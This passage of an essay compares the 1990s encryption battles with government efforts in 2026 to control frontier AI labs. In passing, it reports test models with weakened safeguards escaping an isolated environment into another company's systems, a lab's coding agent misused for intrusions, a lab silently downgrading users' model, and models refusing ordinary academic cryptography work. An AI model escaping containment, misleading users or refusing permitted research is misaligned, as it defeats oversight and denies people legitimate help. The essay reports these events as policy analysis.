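Kehl and colleagues describe the outcome as a victory for a coalition of companies, civil-liberties groups and technical experts, who got "virtually everything for which they had asked". The best evidence for this view is that the result survived a national emergency. A few weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he soon dropped the idea.

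Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, thinks the coalition won much less than it believed. *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (Whittaker, 2024) argues that activists treated the government as the only threat to privacy and otherwise trusted the market. In 1997 the Clinton administration published a plan for Internet commerce that endorsed advertising as a source of revenue and didn't limit how companies tracked their users. When the government freed encryption two years later, companies quickly used it to protect payments, but they could still read their customers' e-mail. Companies collected far more data than government agents could have, and the government could then obtain data from them. Whittaker suspects that officials knowingly accepted this trade, but says she has "no hard proof".

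Bernstein disputes the claim that strong encryption made commercial surveillance possible. He notes that Amazon's annual revenue grew from $16 million in 1996 to $1.6 billion in 1999, while export rules still limited most secure web connections to weak 512-bit RSA keys. Credit bureaus and marketing firms were already compiling computerized files on people in the 1960s. Facebook had half a billion users by 2010, before it encrypted ordinary connections to its site. He also rejects Whittaker's description of the activists, citing a 1993 cypherpunk manifesto that warned people not to rely on corporations for their privacy.

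Bernstein argues persuasively that keeping the export controls would probably not have stopped advertising companies from tracking people, since tracking does not require strong encryption. But his evidence does not refute Whittaker's other point, that the right to use encryption did little for people who relied on companies that stored their messages in readable form.

Other critics say the government secretly got what it wanted after losing the public debate. "And they went and did it anyway, without telling anyone," said Paul Kocher, who helped design the encryption that protects web traffic. According to Ball and colleagues, the NSA was spending more than $250 million a year by 2013 on a project to influence the design of commercial products, partly by working with their makers. The random-number generator Dual EC is the best-known example of a standard the agency apparently weakened.

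Mike McConnell, who ran the NSA during the Clipper dispute, later said of the fight over access to keys, "We lost." In the same interview, reported in the NZ Herald, he said the agency had collected better intelligence since the dispute than ever before. Secret methods may explain only part of this improvement. According to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, the 1990s decision did little damage to intelligence because very few people used encryption, which was expensive and slowed computers down.

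The leaked documents also show that the NSA still could not break some encryption. The right to publish and sell strong encryption, which researchers and companies had won, was valuable even though the agency could often get around the encryption. But that right did not assure them that a particular product was free of secret weaknesses.

### Publicity and legal backing

Researchers in the 1970s learned to take their disputes to the press. Martin Hellman recalled that he and his colleagues "realized that we had a political problem on our hands" and that further technical argument would not help. When they told reporters about the NSA's pressure, they received a "ground swell of support", according to Foley. In 1978 the government lifted the secrecy orders on George Davida and Carl Nicolai's group within months of their protests.

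The evidence that publicity helps comes partly from people it helped. Inventors who quietly obeyed secrecy orders left few accounts, so nobody knows how often publicity would have helped them. Phil Zimmermann's case was famous, but the investigation still lasted nearly three years. Publicity seems to work best against decisions that senior officials have not examined closely or do not want to defend.

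Companies that needed export licenses had more to lose by complaining. Many let trade associations speak for them, which made it harder for officials to punish any one member. Baker said Microsoft did most of its lobbying through associations it dominated.

A university or advocacy group with its own lawyers can tell a researcher whether a threat has any legal force, as Stanford did for Hellman in 1977. It can also pay for a long case. Bernstein's lasted from 1995 to 2003, with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's support, while Zimmermann had to rely on donations. Even a university cannot take on all the risk, and Stanford's lawyer advised two students not to present their own work. Legal backing does not guarantee a win either. Philip Karn and Bernstein challenged much the same rules at about the same time, and their trial judges reached opposite conclusions.

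### Alliances across industry

Baker, who had been on the losing side, said that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins". He thought the privacy groups would have been much weaker alone. Civil-liberties groups and cryptographers could explain why a policy was dangerous, and companies had money and access to politicians. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, spent a day with Bill Gates of Microsoft planning how to overturn the encryption rules, and Gates referred him to lobbyists who knew people close to President Clinton.

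However, these allies wanted different things. In October 1996, 11 companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed an alliance to develop key recovery. It grew to more than 50 members, and an official in Gore's office said the government now had "a critical mass of companies willing to work with us". The members hoped for permission to export 56-bit products. The government granted this permission for six months at a time and could withdraw it from a company that made no progress on key recovery.

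Bidzos belonged to the alliance, but in September 1997 he wrote in *The New York Times* that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. He later said that some members had joined only to avoid refusing the government outright, while others wanted to help. A year after his article, the administration dropped the requirement. Companies had received better export terms for promises that many never had to keep. Reinsch said everyone understood that key recovery "wouldn't work if the companies didn't want to make it work".

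Companies risked little by cooperating in this way because they could delay the work they had promised. They would have risked much more if the government had demanded a finished product first. Their cooperation also helped the administration claim that industry supported a policy that privacy groups were fighting. An alliance between companies and privacy groups may end once its richest members are satisfied. The Congressional Research Service found that the 2000 rules seemed to give industry what it wanted. Companies then had little reason to join a campaign for limits on their own use of personal data.

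### Publishing early

The government never managed to recall a cryptographic method once people had copies. Diffie and Hellman published public-key cryptography before officials could find a way to restrict it, and Zimmermann released PGP before the Senate could act on a clause that might have discouraged it. The government could still make trouble for all three men after publication.

Early publication was not enough to bring strong encryption into ordinary use. Most people got it only when large companies built it into products they already used. Bruce Schneier said of PGP that "it lived and died on [its] usability". The case for publishing early is also much weaker for a new attack than for a new cipher, as Hellman himself accepted. An attack can expose people before they have a replacement for the system it breaks.

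### Voluntary schemes as a first step

Davida feared that the government would make the review of cryptography papers compulsory, but it did not, and Clipper also remained voluntary. Warnings that every voluntary scheme will become compulsory have therefore been wrong about the two main examples.

Their suspicion was still reasonable. Jarvis and Martin quote a classified FBI report from 1992, the year before the Clipper announcement, which proposed banning any encryption that the police could not decrypt in real time. Some officials therefore wanted compulsion from the start and lacked only the votes. The conditions on research grants came closer to what Davida feared. In December 1980, while Davida's group was still designing its voluntary plan, Leonard Adleman had to accept a possible 60-day delay in publishing as a condition of his grant.

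Two examples are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that anyone considering a voluntary scheme should ask which officials want to make it compulsory and whether they would need a new law. The review of papers had written limits, including the author's right to publish despite an objection. Such limits help participants notice when a request has become a demand.

### When a company cannot speak

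Publicity and alliances are of little use to a company that cannot legally discuss its case. In 2007 the government ordered Yahoo to help it monitor foreign users' communications without individual warrants. Yahoo refused and argued in a secret surveillance court that the order violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. It lost in 2008, and lost again in a secret appeals court. In 2014, after the appeals court agreed to unseal documents from the case, Yahoo disclosed that the government had threatened to fine it $250,000 a day.

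Yahoo had good lawyers and a serious constitutional argument, but its customers could not object to an order they did not know about. Other companies could not openly join its challenge, and when the court published a version of its opinion in 2009, it removed Yahoo's name. Yahoo's defeat shows how much the successes of the 1970s and 1990s depended on the freedom to complain publicly, though one case does not prove that secret challenges always fail. In 2013 the small e-mail company Lavabit shut down rather than give the government what the company considered confidential customer information.

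Apple was able to fight in public. In February 2016 a federal judge ordered it to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of an attacker in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that would let agents guess the passcode without the phone's usual protections. Apple refused, saying this would create a "backdoor" and set a dangerous precedent, according to The Week's *Ex-NSA, CIA chief Michael Hayden sides with Apple*. Google's chief executive and Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, supported Apple. According to Fortune (2016), Hayden said several other current and retired officials agreed.

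The FBI dropped its case against Apple after it reportedly paid outsiders who knew of a flaw in the phone. Apple did not have to write software to help unlock it, but because no higher court decided whether a judge could order the company to do so, Apple had not established that it could refuse the next time.

Jarvis and Martin think the Snowden disclosures had given American companies a commercial reason to show foreign customers that they were independent of the government. They use Alan Rozenshtein's account of three ways in which technology companies resist surveillance, and find all three in Apple's case:

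- Insisting on formal legal process and challenging demands in court.
- Redesigning products so that the company is less able to help.
- Publicizing demands and lobbying to change the policy.

### Designing a product so that the company cannot comply

A company that keeps no readable copy of its customers' data and no key to it has nothing useful to hand over. The 1994 wiretap law allowed this. Its legislative history, quoted by Kehl and colleagues, states that a telephone carrier may offer encryption "for which it does not retain the ability to decrypt communications". In September 2014 Apple announced that its new phone software would encrypt customers' data by default, and Google soon made a similar announcement.

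Whittaker illustrates the risk of companies keeping readable messages with the case of a Nebraska woman who had helped her daughter obtain an abortion. Facebook's owner, Meta, gave the police the woman's messages, which became key evidence in the prosecution that sent her to prison for two years. If Meta had not been able to read the messages, the police could still have looked for them on the mother's and daughter's phones, but they could not have obtained the text from the company.

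The San Bernardino case exposed a gap in this defense. Apple did not have the passcode, but it could write new software that the phone would accept as genuine, so the FBI asked for that instead. A company that can change a product after selling it may be ordered to weaken it. Investigators can also find a flaw in a well-designed product without the company's help, as the FBI's outside helpers did.

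A serious objection to designing products this way is that a judge may find good reason to search a phone, and nobody will be able to carry out the search. Keith Alexander, another former NSA director, warned that terrorists would exploit this. Baker thinks the public has only begun to experience the "very unhappy consequences" of encryption that police cannot break even with a warrant. Michael Chertoff, a former prosecutor and secretary of homeland security, replied that he had often had to convict mobsters without recordings of their conversations, using photographs and witnesses instead. He thought that weakening American products would send criminals to foreign ones.

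The lawyer Jim Dempsey, who worked for a civil-liberties group in the 1990s, pointed out to Jarvis and Martin that delay used to help the government but now helps technology companies. Export controls stayed in force until somebody changed them. Apple, however, needed no license to turn on encryption in 2014, and officials who wanted to reverse its decision needed a new law. In October 2015 the Obama administration decided not to ask Congress for one.

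## Which conditions of the 1990s hold for frontier AI labs

Apple could build a phone and keep no key to it. An AI lab that sells access to a hosted model cannot step aside in the same way, because it has to run the model whenever a customer asks a question. An order to the lab can therefore affect every customer at once. Frontier AI differs from encryption in other ways that matter to a government trying to control it:

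| Condition | Encryption in the 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 | Government's position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for anyone who has the weights, but the leading American labs keep theirs secret | Stronger while the weights stay secret |
| Chips and power | An ordinary computer | Large data centers | Stronger |
| Number of firms | Hundreds, in nearly 70 countries | A handful, nearly all in the United States and China | Stronger |
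| Form of the product | Customers had their own copies | Mostly hosted by the lab | Stronger |
| Foreign alternatives | Many, but seldom built into everyday software | Chinese models that anyone can download | Weaker |
| Government as customer | Vital to a few equipment makers, minor for software companies | Apparently a small share of sales | Similar |
| Foreign staff | A side issue in most disputes | Labs recruit worldwide | Stronger |
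| Public opinion | 80 percent opposed Clipper in one poll | Concern about the companies as well as officials | Unclear |
| Developers' own view | Encryption makes people safer | The models can be dangerous | Stronger |

Foreign staff make a lab vulnerable in a way that encryption companies were not. Those companies could always sell strong products to Americans without a license. A lab whose foreign engineers are barred from using its newest model will have trouble developing the next one, even if it gives up every foreign customer.

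Public opinion is harder to compare. People who disliked Clipper mostly distrusted the government. In her 2019 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung found that public concern about AI had so far centered on the companies, after episodes such as a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Her examples predate today's chatbots, but they suggest a lab cannot count on the public to take its side.

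A government that buys little from an AI lab can still hurt the lab's sales if the lab's customers also supply the government. Anthropic's agreement with the Defense Department was worth a small fraction of the revenue the company feared losing to the government's measures in 2026. Most of that loss would have come from private customers, many of whom were alarmed because they also did business with the military.

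### Hosted models and scarce chips

Labs are arguably easier to coerce than encryption vendors, first because they need large physical facilities to make their product. Diffie and Hellman needed little more than paper and time to think. Training a frontier model takes a data center full of specialized chips, which its owner cannot hide or quickly move abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. They also estimate that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, the cost would rise by a factor of 32 (2^5) to 525 (3.5^5) over five years, so few newcomers could afford to compete.

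Few companies develop frontier AI, so officials have few to watch. Dean Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that this small number lets the law deal with frontier development without a huge increase in government capacity. To control encryption as closely in the 1990s, officials would have had to monitor every programmer who could copy a cipher from a textbook.

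The way labs sell their models also helps the government. *The crypto wars are back this time over AI models*, a blog post by the software vendor Corgea, mostly predicts that AI controls will fail as encryption controls did, but concedes that a hosted model has "a real chokepoint". The lab can cut off a user, or change what the model will do after people have come to rely on it.

Pressure on one company can thus reach thousands of researchers who have no dealings with the government. In his essay *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) reports that frontier models had begun refusing to help his fellow cryptographers with ordinary academic work, including tasks the same models would have done weeks earlier. Anthropic announced broad new limits on cryptography while he was writing. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but warns that the NSA "could win the next Crypto War without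 firing a shot".

His evidence of refusals comes from what colleagues have told him, and academics managed without such models until very recently. But models now find flaws that experts have missed, so cryptographers who cannot use the best ones will be at a disadvantage when they test new ciphers. Academics also had no part in the bargain. In the 1980s each author chose whether to send a paper to the NSA, whereas a lab can now accept limits on behalf of every academic who uses its models. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, an article for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Castro (2026) warns that restricting the search for flaws could leave the government itself more exposed to attack.

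Using this chokepoint strains relations with allies. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's two models in June without warning or contractual remedy. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guaranteed access and to keep models they can run themselves. In the 1990s foreign customers who distrusted American encryption could buy other products or write their own, but most countries cannot train a replacement for a frontier model. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a paper by the Brazilian official Vinicius Santana Gomes, cites a 2024 finding that only 30 countries had public cloud centers with the graphics chips that AI uses. Allies may resent American control of AI more than they resented the encryption rules and still be less able to escape it.

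### Why controls may fail anyway

Those who expect the old pattern to repeat reply that even if a government controls a lab, other people will learn to do what the lab can do. Until they do, in Corgea's words, a restriction "binds the law-abiding first". The best evidence comes from Chinese labs. In January 2025 DeepSeek, which worked under American limits on chip exports, released a model that it claimed could rival the leading American ones, and let anyone download it. Smugglers also evade the chip limits. Gomes cites a case in which they moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months.

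Falling costs strengthen this argument. Ball estimated in 2025 that better algorithms and cheaper computing cut the cost of a given AI capability by about 90% within a year. If that pace continued, a capability that cost $100 million to produce would cost $1 million two years later. A rule aimed at a few rich companies would then have to cover many small ones.

Supporters of controls can answer, as intelligence officials did in the 1990s, that even a temporary delay is worthwhile. Encryption controls kept strong ciphers out of much everyday software for years. An AI control may gain only months, but that is useful if defenders use the time to fix the flaws that a new model can find. Ball sees a similar value in watching the frontier, since it shows the government what many more people will soon be able to do. This is a good argument for a short restriction with a definite purpose, but not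 for a permanent one, because the protection fades while the burden on users and researchers continues.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, most resemble the encryption programs of the 1990s. Their developers cannot recall the copies or switch them off. According to Gomes, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free programs let people run smaller ones on home computers, where no company can monitor their use.

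The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic restored Fable 5, and promised to publish the weights that month. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its hacking ability. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
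| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |
| Browser flaws, out of 41, that the model used to run code of its choice | 0 | 20 on average for the most capable |

The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the table indicates. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models may therefore be smaller for a criminal in practice than it was in the tests.

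A downloaded model is less useful for getting around government restrictions than PGP was. PGP gave home users encryption that was hard for any government to break, and a copy remained just as useful after a company built something better. An open-weight model that trails the frontier lets people get around restrictions on older capabilities, but it doesn't give them the newest ones.

Running the largest models is also much harder than copying them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on one large hard drive, but to run it at full speed, a user has to hold it in the memory of AI chips. That takes 15 chips with 192 gigabytes each (2,800 ÷ 192 = 14.6), or eight if the user compresses each weight to half a byte. A company or a criminal group can rent that many chips, though a hobbyist usually cannot. A government could try to monitor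 the firms that rent them out.

The American government can try to stop an American lab from publishing weights, though the courts have not decided whether weights are speech. It cannot give the same order to Moonshot or Alibaba, and Woodward and Rogoyski say that Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. A country that switches from American to Chinese models still depends on a foreign supplier, because the Chinese government could restrict future releases, but the country would keep the copies it already had.

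Gomes thinks that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative would push people toward services that nobody monitors. He would put the controls in the hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running and an international body to check them, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear sites. His plan has some of Clipper's weaknesses, because nearly everyone would have to use the new chips and millions of older ones would stay in service. It has a better chance than Clipper in one respect, because few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas any competent programmer could write encryption software without escrow. Gomes acknowledges the problems of older hardware and civil liberties.

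### When developers warn about their own product

In the 1990s, cryptographers told officials that strong encryption would make the country safer. Leaders of AI labs say their models will help defenders but can also be dangerous. The labs have supplied much of the evidence for that danger, so they cannot easily accuse officials of inventing it. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to try to break into about 30 organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had got out of a supposedly isolated environment and into another company's live systems.

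Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some warnings also serve to impress investors, though they call this part of their argument speculative. The June order counts against that suspicion in Anthropic's case, because the order hurt the company and was reportedly prompted in part by the company's own description of its models' hacking ability.

The best argument for state control under law is that a failure at a lab could injure people who never agreed to the risk and cannot vote out the lab's executives. VandeHei's reporting that officials have quietly rejected unreleased models also suggests that the government already controls labs, but without clear rules. A statute could set published tests, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, most of which encryption exporters lacked for years. Courts would also find such a statute easier to review than a private letter or a telephone call.

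Some lab leaders now ask for binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block risky training. His stated motive is safety. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company wanted rules that would shut out its rivals. Sacks was inferring a motive, although large labs could certainly bear the cost of testing more easily than small ones. Nothing quite like this happened in the cryptography wars, when companies mainly demanded fewer rules.

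Critics of state control worry that fear of AI will concentrate power. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes how Anthropic, when it released Fable 5, switched users to a weaker model without telling them if their requests looked like attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. Researchers accused the company of hampering open-source work and misleading its users, and it apologized and made the switch visible. A safeguard that protects the public can also protect a lab from competition, and officials who approve it may not be able to tell which it mainly does.

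Ball objects that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify labs that volunteer. A certified lab would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. The most careless lab may stay out of a voluntary scheme, though it would then face those lawsuits without protection.

Requiring approval for releases would also leave some of the danger unaddressed. OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test, which a rule covering only public release would not have prevented. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who removed the safeguards and failed to isolate the system, and they want regulators to pay more attention to how labs contain and deploy their models.

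Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), in *From Clipper Chips to Claude*, a law firm's blog post, draw a different lesson from the 1990s. They argue that weakening a safety feature for one powerful user weakens it for everyone, whether the feature is encryption or a model's safeguards. That was true of a system that stored everyone's keys, but it applies poorly to Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which was mainly about contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. A contract that lets the military use Claude for surveillance does not change the Claude that other customers use. Lee and colleagues also write that the government invoked the Defense Production Act, but Hegseth only threatened to invoke it.

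### Leung's predictions

Leung's thesis allows a more direct test of the comparison, because in 2019 she used the history of cryptography and two other technologies to predict the politics of AI. Her model covers technologies with many economic uses and great importance to national security. It has three actors: the state, firms, and researchers. Each has its own goals, and four things help or limit it:

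- Money for research.
- The ability to innovate.
- Laws and regulations, which the state can change and the others must obey.
- Public concern.

At first, researchers make the discoveries and the state pays for much of the work. As the technology matures, firms take over both roles. The state then depends more on the firms' products for its own defense, but it also tries harder to keep those products from foreign rivals, which brings it into conflict with the firms more often.

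Leung tested the model on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. In cryptography, independent researchers started the modern field and then lost influence as companies built the products. The companies fought the government in public and won freer exports, while some quietly cooperated with it. The state had more power over aerospace firms, which could not survive without its contracts.

Leung's model fits this history fairly well, but that is weak evidence for it, because she refined the model while studying the cases and later added factors to explain where they differed from it. Her three main predictions about AI are a fairer test.

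She first predicted that the government would use export controls against AI firms and researchers, and that the controls would have limited effect on software. The government did so with a short-lived rule on model weights in 2025 and the order against Anthropic in 2026. Her doubts about their effect were partly right. The order shut down a service within hours, which no encryption control could have done, but Kimi K3 still appeared the next month.

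Leung also expected AI companies to divide over working with the state. She thought well-known companies would be more likely to refuse, while less visible ones, such as defense contractors, would cooperate. She had seen Google decline to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, after more than 4,000 employees objected in 2018. AI companies did divide in 2026, but not according to how well known they were. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, accepted the Defense Department's terms within hours of Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic had been selling to defense agencies since 2024, so both companies were willing to sell but disagreed about the conditions.

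Leung's last prediction was that researchers would lose influence, and that governments would limit their work through measures such as visa rules and prepublication review. The clearances and early access to discoveries that the NSA reportedly proposed in 2026 are close to what she described. The prediction is hard to assess because she defines researchers as people at universities and nonprofit institutions but relies heavily on protests by company employees. University researchers have probably lost influence, since they now depend on the labs' models. It is less clear whether researchers inside the labs have. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but their employers did not join them.

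The model also does not account for elections. It implies that state control will grow as a technology matures, but a new president revoked the 2023 reporting rules in 2025, and his administration then imposed harsher measures on one company in 2026. Leung did warn that AI might be an exception to her pattern, for example because rivalry with China might let the state direct American companies far more successfully than before. The administration's reported request that competing labs pause their cryptography research looks more like that exception than like anything in the 1990s, although it is unclear whether all of them complied.

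### Should labs cooperate early?

If a lab expects the government to coerce it sooner or later, it may do better to offer cooperation while it can still bargain. A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose a damaging order would cost the lab *L*, and the chance of one is *p* if the lab keeps its distance and *q* if it cooperates. Cooperation at a cost of *C* then pays if:

*C* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*

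For example, if an order would cost a company $2 billion and cooperation cuts the chance of that order from 30 to 20 percent, cooperation is worth up to $200 million. Nobody knows the real figures, but the events of 2026 show that *L* can be very large for a company that sells a hosted service.

The AI labs' experience gives less reason to think that cooperation makes *q* small. Anthropic had a long record of working with the government but was still the target of both the supply-chain-risk designation and the June export order. OpenAI and Google also worked with the government and received neither. Cooperation may have helped them, or they may have been spared because they avoided a public quarrel. Cooperation can also raise the chance of coercion. Officials cared much more about Anthropic's limits on Claude once the military was using it, and an agency that sees a lab's discoveries early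 knows what to restrict.

Cooperation would demand more of a lab than it did of the members of the 1996 key-recovery alliance, who could put off the work they had promised. Labs have agreed to provide early access and staff time, and reportedly to halt some research. Officials can soon see whether a lab has kept such promises, so stalling is much harder.

Security agencies have skills that labs need. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to attack the best models in tests and to handle an encryption crisis. He may be exaggerating, since the civilian Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped to test Kimi K3. Whether civilian agencies have enough experts matters to labs, because an agency without them may rely on the NSA. NIST did so with Dual EC, and the NSA's intelligence mission then shaped a standard meant to protect the public.

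The record only partly supports reading the labs' recent behavior as a response to expected coercion. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the civilian center about their progress toward breaking encryption, and private discussions with the administration had been under way since the summer. All three welcomed the government's public warning in December. Publicly, the labs and their leaders have attributed their caution to the danger of the discoveries. Anthropic has separately warned investors that the government might act against it again, so it knew the risk. It plausibly shared its findings partly to reduce that risk, but this is an inference, and a lab worried only about security might have done the same.

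The precedent supports cooperation on written terms better than it supports cooperation in general. Authors who joined the voluntary review of the 1980s knew what they had to submit and that they could publish over an objection. A lab can most easily win similar terms before an agency depends on its product and before the lab has an export license to lose. Labs would also bargain better together, as software companies did through their trade associations, because officials could not then play them off against each other. Ball warns that labs may break antitrust law if they share safety information directly, so they would need the government or a private body as a go-between.
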